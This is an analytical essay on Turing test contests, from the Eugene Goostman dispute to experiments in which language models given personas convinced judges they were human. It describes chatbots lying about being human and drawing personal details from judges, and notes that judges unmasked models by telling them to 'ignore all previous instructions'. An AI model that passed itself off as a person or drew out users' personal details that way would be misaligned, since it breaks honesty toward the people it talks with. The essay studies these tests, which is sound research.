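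Machines have to say false things to pass as people. When a judge in 2008 asked Jabberwacky whether it was a robot, it replied that it was human and came from California. In 2014, Eugene warned a judge that anything it said about itself would be dishonest, then claimed to be a son of Rockefeller who had arrived by limousine. The judge still took it for a man and a native speaker of English, so the absurd lie did no harm, as with Ronaldo. There are too few examples to establish a pattern, but they suggest that judges cared less about whether a statement was true than about whether a person might plausibly have made it.

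### Jokes

Shah and Warwick discuss four conversations from 2012 and 2014 in which they think a machine was funny. Two judges called the machine human, one was unsure and one correctly identified it as a machine. In that last conversation, the machine said it had poured milk instead of oil over its breakfast and the breakfast had rusted, which the judge called a cheap joke.

Hidden humans who joked sometimes failed to convince judges that they were human. When a judge asked the man who had failed to see "pasta" in "pastasciutta" to name three items of clothing, he answered "Frank, James and Betty", and the judge did not recognise him as human. In 2014, Jane asked a woman how many left hands she had. The woman replied that she had the same number as right hands, and Jane called her a machine, again with a mark of 20 out of 100. Warwick and Shah advise anyone who wants to be recognised as human,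 "Do not be humorous, the judge may not understand".

The examples don't support a general rule about humour. The Ronaldo joke seems to have helped a human, but Warwick and Shah list humour among the tactics that help machines. The effect probably depends on whether the judge gets the joke, since an answer the judge doesn't understand looks like one from a program that has failed to follow the conversation. By this reasoning humour can explain either verdict, so a joke alone doesn't help to predict what a judge will decide.

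### Sex and native language

The organisers did not count a mistake about a person's sex as a wrong identification, but these mistakes also offer evidence of how judges reason. In the 2008 final, a local newspaper reporter talked to a man who was annoyed at getting no free coffee and a woman who was studying cybernetics. She took the man for a woman and the woman for a teenage boy. Shah and Warwick suspect she relied on stereotypes about who chats and who studies engineering. Another judge, whose first language was Chinese, greeted both partners as "lady". The man told him he had guessed wrong, but the judge still recorded the man as female and the woman as male.

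Shah and Warwick write that judges got the sex wrong 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. But that figure is the share of human pairs, 12 of 24, in which the judge made at least one such mistake. Together with the four pairs that Shah and Warwick print, this count shows that judges were wrong about between 14 and 22 of the 48 people, so they may have done somewhat better than chance.

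Judges could attribute the same kind of language fault to foreignness or to bad programming, and some judges chose wrongly in each direction. In the 2008 final, a judge asked an international student for his favourite film, and the student returned the question. The judge called him a machine, explaining that he had "missed some questions". Several judges who noticed the odd English of Eugene, a chatbot, took it as evidence of a foreigner.

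### Advice to judges and designers

In *Human misidentification in Turing tests*, Warwick and Shah (2015) use the 2012 errors to identify questioning strategies that mislead judges and conversational habits that designers should avoid. In *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, they say a good interrogator draws out emotional responses and builds a conversation of some depth. They think arithmetic questions are a waste of time because humans and machines will both pretend they can't do arithmetic.

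At least one transcript contradicts them about arithmetic. In round 15 of the 2008 final, a judge asked both partners for the square root of 4,598,998. The human guessed something over 2,200, which is slightly too high, and explained that he had no calculator. Jabberwacky said it could of course work out the answer and, when pressed, replied "Iraklis".

Warwick and Shah recommend that designers of customer service chatbots have them ask more questions, both to keep a conversation going and to find out what a user wants. Designers should not assume that users share the chatbot's knowledge or can state their needs clearly, and should also plan for users who lie to confuse it. The tactics they list as useful for a program trying to pass as human include stock questions and an occasional spelling mistake.

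Warwick also argued that such tests could help protect people from online fraud. In the 2015 report, Warwick and Shah say they want to find out whether some groups of people are easier to deceive, which they call crucial to improving trust in online transactions. They were still analysing age and sex for this purpose in 2016, so the argument rested on a result they did not yet have. The judges also knew that one partner was a machine and were trying to catch it, whereas someone who receives a fraudulent message usually has no such warning, and the sender may well be human.

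The transcripts contain one warning about fraud that doesn't depend on the verdicts. Judges gave personal details to a stranger even though they were on guard against a machine. In five of the ten conversations in which Eugene escaped detection, it asked judges where they lived or came from, and they told it. One of them had already given her occupation, and another her first name.

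## What passing the test means

The University of Reading announced the result on 8 June 2014, the day after the Royal Society tests ended, in a press release titled *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014). In it, Warwick declared that Eugene Goostman was the first program to pass Turing's test. He expected some people to reply that other programs had already passed, and answered that this event had included more simultaneous comparisons than any earlier one, that independent adjudicators had verified the scores, and that judges could ask about anything. He also called a machine that could pass for a trusted person "a wake-up call to cybercrime".

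According to the release, a program passes if judges mistake it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time in five-minute conversations, and Eugene convinced 33 per cent of the judges. The 33 per cent included the four unsure judges, as Coventry University acknowledged in October.

If 30 per cent was enough to pass, older programs could also claim to have passed. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* cites PARRY, a program that posed as a person with schizophrenia and reportedly fooled 48 per cent of psychiatrists in 1972. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* cites Cleverbot's score of 59 per cent in 2011. Warwick's claim that Eugene Goostman was the first to pass therefore depends on the conditions he listed as well as the score.

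The science writer Simon Singh complained to the university that its press release had caused exaggerated coverage, and published the emails in *University of Reading stands by its appalling Turing Test press release*. Shah replied that the backlash came from ignorance of what the Turing test was, and that she stood by the release. The university's head of news, Charles Heymann, added that Warwick had always described Eugene as "a clever but limited computer programme". Singh thought this conflicted with the release's claim of a historic milestone in artificial intelligence. Warwick and Shah argued the following year that a program can pass the test without being very intelligent, which would make the two descriptions compatible. But the release didn't explain this, and it called Eugene a supercomputer until the university corrected it.

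### Thirty per cent as a pass mark

Shah told Singh that the 30 per cent came from Turing's 1950 sentence about the average interrogator. Warwick and Shah (2015) give the full argument in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*. They admit that Turing never listed rules for passing, but he wrote this sentence after describing the game, and they say it is the only place where he attached figures to it. If the interrogator is right no more than 70 per cent of the time, at least 30 per cent of the verdicts must be wrong, so a machine that causes that many wrong verdicts in five-minute conversations has passed. They infer from Turing's 1952 mention of a jury that a test needs at least twelve judges but not hundreds.

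The subtraction is correct, but it doesn't make the figure a pass mark, because a forecast of how well machines will do by a certain date need not be the standard they have to meet. Turing began the sentence with "I believe that in about fifty years' time", and Warwick and Shah concede that it "appeared to have been written more in the sense of a prediction".

Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing at Imperial, made this objection in 2014. Imperial's article points to a different standard in Turing's paper, which is whether the interrogator is wrong as often when the players are a machine and a human as when they are a man and a woman. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the 70 per cent figure as a prediction separate from the criterion. Experimenters can make the comparison with a man and a woman without a number from Turing, by running both games and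 counting the errors. Warwick and Shah never ran both games. Their human pairs in 2008 came closest, but nobody in those pairs was pretending to be of the other sex.

The 1952 broadcast supports Warwick and Shah better, because Turing did speak of passing there, and the considerable proportion of the jury he required could well mean 30 per cent. But a juror who is unsure has not been taken in, so the same passage counts against including Eugene's four unsure verdicts. Turing's longer forecast of at least a hundred years in the broadcast also suggests that he regarded 30 per cent after five minutes as an early stage.

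### Test length

Warwick and Shah argue that Turing set a test of five minutes, "no more and no less", because he gave no other duration. This argument depends on the same sentence and has the same weakness. Their practical reason, that chatbots were not ready for 20 minutes, justifies choosing a short test but is not evidence of what Turing wanted.

Even "five minutes" is ambiguous when a judge has two partners. Warwick and Shah report that the AI researcher Donald Michie took it to mean about two and a half minutes with each. They call the alternative, five minutes with each and ten in total, "the Sloman view".

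Imperial's article also argues, without citing any passage from Turing, that he would have required much longer conversations as proof of human-level AI. Warwick and Shah joke in response that if a machine can fool people for five minutes without harm, but fooling them for ten would end humanity, there must be a fatal length somewhere in between. The joke works against anyone who thinks a particular conversation length proves human-level intelligence. But a longer test can provide better evidence without any such threshold, because each further question gives the machine another chance to fail. In 2008, for example, Jabberwacky's stored answer about its job held up for one question and failed at the next.

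### From a pass to the singularity

The joke about the end of humanity refers to the argument that the 2015 paper mainly opposes, which Warwick and Shah assemble from two people's views. They attribute to Shanahan the claim that a machine would need human-level intelligence to pass the test. They take from the inventor Ray Kurzweil the claim that such machines would design ever more powerful successors until events were beyond human control, a point he calls the singularity. If both claims were true, Eugene's pass would mean that humanity was doomed. Warwick and Shah reject Shanahan's claim and explicitly decline to dispute Kurzweil's.

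They had some reason to attribute the first claim to Shanahan, who said that "of course" the test had not been passed and that researchers were still a very long way from human-level AI. But he also called Turing's thought experiment "fraught with problems". The article's objections to the 30 per cent mark and to Eugene's persona don't depend on any link between passing and intelligence, so he could give up that link and still deny that Eugene had passed. Shanahan, Warwick and Shah agreed that Eugene did not have human-level intelligence, but disagreed about whether its performance should be called passing.

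Warwick and Shah conclude that a machine that passes "exhibits a capability in communication", which does not amount to human-level intelligence or consciousness. They cite the linguist Noam Chomsky, who asked why Turing chose language, which is only one part of human intelligence. They also quote Turing's suggestion that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. His suggestion is good evidence that he did not equate success in the game with thinking like a human.

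But Warwick and Shah go too far when they write that Turing never treated the game as any indication of intelligence. He offered it in place of the question "Can machines think?", and they themselves point out that his 1948 report, which contains an earlier version of the game, begins with the question of whether machinery can show intelligent behaviour. They even write that people would have to concede that a machine was thinking if it did well enough, but they never decide whether Eugene was thinking.

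The psychologist Gary Marcus also dismissed the result. According to Nautilus, he thought it showed more about how easily people are fooled than about the arrival of intelligent machines. In a New Yorker article that Warwick and Shah quote, he wrote that Turing had envisioned a flexible intelligence, able to master anything from tying shoes to tenth-grade biology. They object that Marcus was reading his own ideas into Turing. They may be right about Turing, but their objection doesn't affect Marcus's point about gullibility, which is close to their own conclusion.

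Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, gave his reason in the title of an article: cognitive science is about "designing lifelong performance capacity not short-term fooling". Warwick and Shah describe him as seeing the test as a way of modelling the human mind by reproducing what it can do with words. On that view, fooling a third of judges for five minutes would achieve little, whatever Turing meant by 30 per cent. Warwick and Shah answer only that Harnad's interpretation doesn't imply the end of humanity either, though Harnad had not suggested that it did.

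### The silent machine

Warwick and Shah's most unusual argument is that a machine could pass by saying nothing. They illustrate it with a conversation from the Royal Society tests in which Cleverbot, apparently because of a technical fault, never replied. The judge sent six messages over five minutes, including "is no response an answer" and "silence is golden", and then gave an unsure verdict. Under Warwick and Shah's rule, this verdict scores a point for the machine. Cleverbot deceived only two of its 30 judges, and this judge was one of them if the published total includes this test.

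Warwick and Shah report other cases in which a judge gave the same verdict on a silent partner. They acknowledge that in a simultaneous test, a judge who is sure that one partner is human should be able to work out that the silent one is a machine. But they say that in practice judges seemed to assess the silent partner separately. A machine that is switched off could therefore pass, even though nobody would call it intelligent.

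This example supports their claim that a pass is no proof of intelligence. But a machine that is switched off has no capability in communication either, so the example also contradicts their account of what a pass shows. It conflicts, too, with their earlier statement in the same paper that a machine must give "satisfactory" and "sustained" answers.

The loophole comes mainly from counting unsure verdicts in the machine's favour. Turing's interrogator could not answer "unsure", so a silent machine would gain only if the interrogator chose it as the human over a person who was answering. If Warwick and Shah had counted only "human" verdicts, Cleverbot would have gained nothing from this conversation, but Eugene would have fallen well short of 30 per cent. The argument therefore weakens their pass mark more than it weakens their critics' views.

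### Statements before and after 2014

In his 1997 book *March of the Machines*, Warwick predicted that intelligent machines would take over from humans. In 2012 he told Imanol R.H., in *Cíborgs. Entrevista con Kevin Warwick*, that he could see only a catastrophic outcome if such machines acted independently of people. The 2015 paper does not contradict these views, because it denies only that passing the Turing test is a sign that a machine has this kind of intelligence.

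Claims about the 2014 result became more modest. Heymann told Singh that Warwick and Shah considered it "a highly significant milestone". In a 2016 interview about their Cambridge University Press book, one of them said that machines able to play Turing's game satisfactorily, as he envisaged, did not yet exist. The speaker was probably Shah, since the answers use two of Turing's phrases that she had quoted to Singh, "satisfactory and sustained" and "easy contrivance".

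The speaker said the Royal Society result was perhaps "the first challenge being overcome", and that even this depended on interpreting one statement of Turing's while "ignoring what he said before and after". Critics had made much the same objection in 2014, when Shah attributed the backlash to ignorance. If Shah was the speaker, she had largely come to agree with the critics, though the interview does not show that Warwick had.

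### Tests of language models

Large language models, which learn to produce text from vast quantities of writing, have since done much better than Eugene. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran simultaneous tests of several models. They reported the first two experiments in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and added a third, with a longer time limit, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

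The first two experiments involved 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge had up to five minutes with a human and a machine on a split screen, and then had to say which was the human, with no option to answer "unsure". Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information about the game. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Eliza was included to check that judges were paying attention.

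The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | 59% (89 of 150) |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% (84 of 151) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | Not tested |
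| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | Not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | Not tested |
| Eliza | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 17% (16 of 95) |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if judges did no better than chance, which meant that they chose the machine as the human about half the time or more. All three models with a persona met this standard, and judges chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than they chose the real person.

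These results show that 30 per cent is a low mark. Eliza would have reached it with two more wrong verdicts from the Prolific judges. Some of the people who chose Eliza explained that it was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI, so a program can gain points just by not behaving as judges expect a machine to. Jones and Bergen write that a machine has now passed the test "for the first time", which contradicts Warwick's announcement in 2014 that a program had passed.

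The persona raised GPT-4.5's overall score from 36 to 73 per cent. John Barnden had wanted this kind of comparison for Eugene, although a young person who uses slang has a different excuse for odd answers than a foreign child does.

The 15-minute experiment, with 205 new participants, is relevant to the dispute over test length. Judges and their partners exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the shorter test, and both language models still passed. Eliza and LLaMa-3.1, the two programs that Prolific judges met at both lengths, each did about ten percentage points worse in the longer test. Chance could explain either drop (p is about 0.1 for each, calculated from the published counts), but together they suggest that extra time helps judges a little. It did not help enough to stop the language models from passing, so test length matters less for them than it did for the chatbots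 of 2014.

Jones and Bergen note that judges in earlier three-party tests detected older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025), Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues disputed claims that such models could pass.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a more recent test, in Finnish, in May 2026. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, they expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because its training data would contain much less Finnish than English. They had the model write its own instructions for playing a human, instead of using a persona written by researchers. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, so the model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each on average, while also answering someone else's.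 With so few judges, the result cannot rule out a moderate ability to detect the model.

Judges in Finland often treated colloquial language as a sign of a human, and those judgements were wrong more often than right. Asking about personal experiences and feelings helped these judges slightly, but in Jones and Bergen's experiments, asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen's judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Warwick and Shah's advice to draw out emotional responses may therefore be less useful against language models than it was against chatbots.

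Other researchers have changed the format of the test. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in groups and all acted as judges, and people sometimes mistook models for humans. Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a model could imitate one person using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real person over the model in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not enough to tell whether they were doing better than guessing.

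Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and does not directly test intelligence. Only 12 per cent of their games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and judges were often right when they took a partner's ignorance as a sign of humanity. Jones and Bergen therefore agree with Warwick and Shah that a pass does not establish human-level intelligence, and their evidence is much stronger than the example of a silent chatbot. But they also argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain success, since a machine has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with.

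The link that Warwick and Shah attacked persists. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI centre at Cambridge University, summarises a Science article's argument that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of superintelligence, years after researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark.

Warwick has made no known statements about language models since 2023. Shah has commented on them several times, including in an IEEE Spectrum interview that Coventry University's *Is the Turing test dead?* (2023) records. In Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing*, she responded to a proposal that models be tested by asking them to explain their reasoning. She pointed out that the Turing test already allows such questions. She thought the greater difficulty was that researchers had not agreed on what intelligence is, and asked how anyone could be building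 artificial general intelligence without that agreement.
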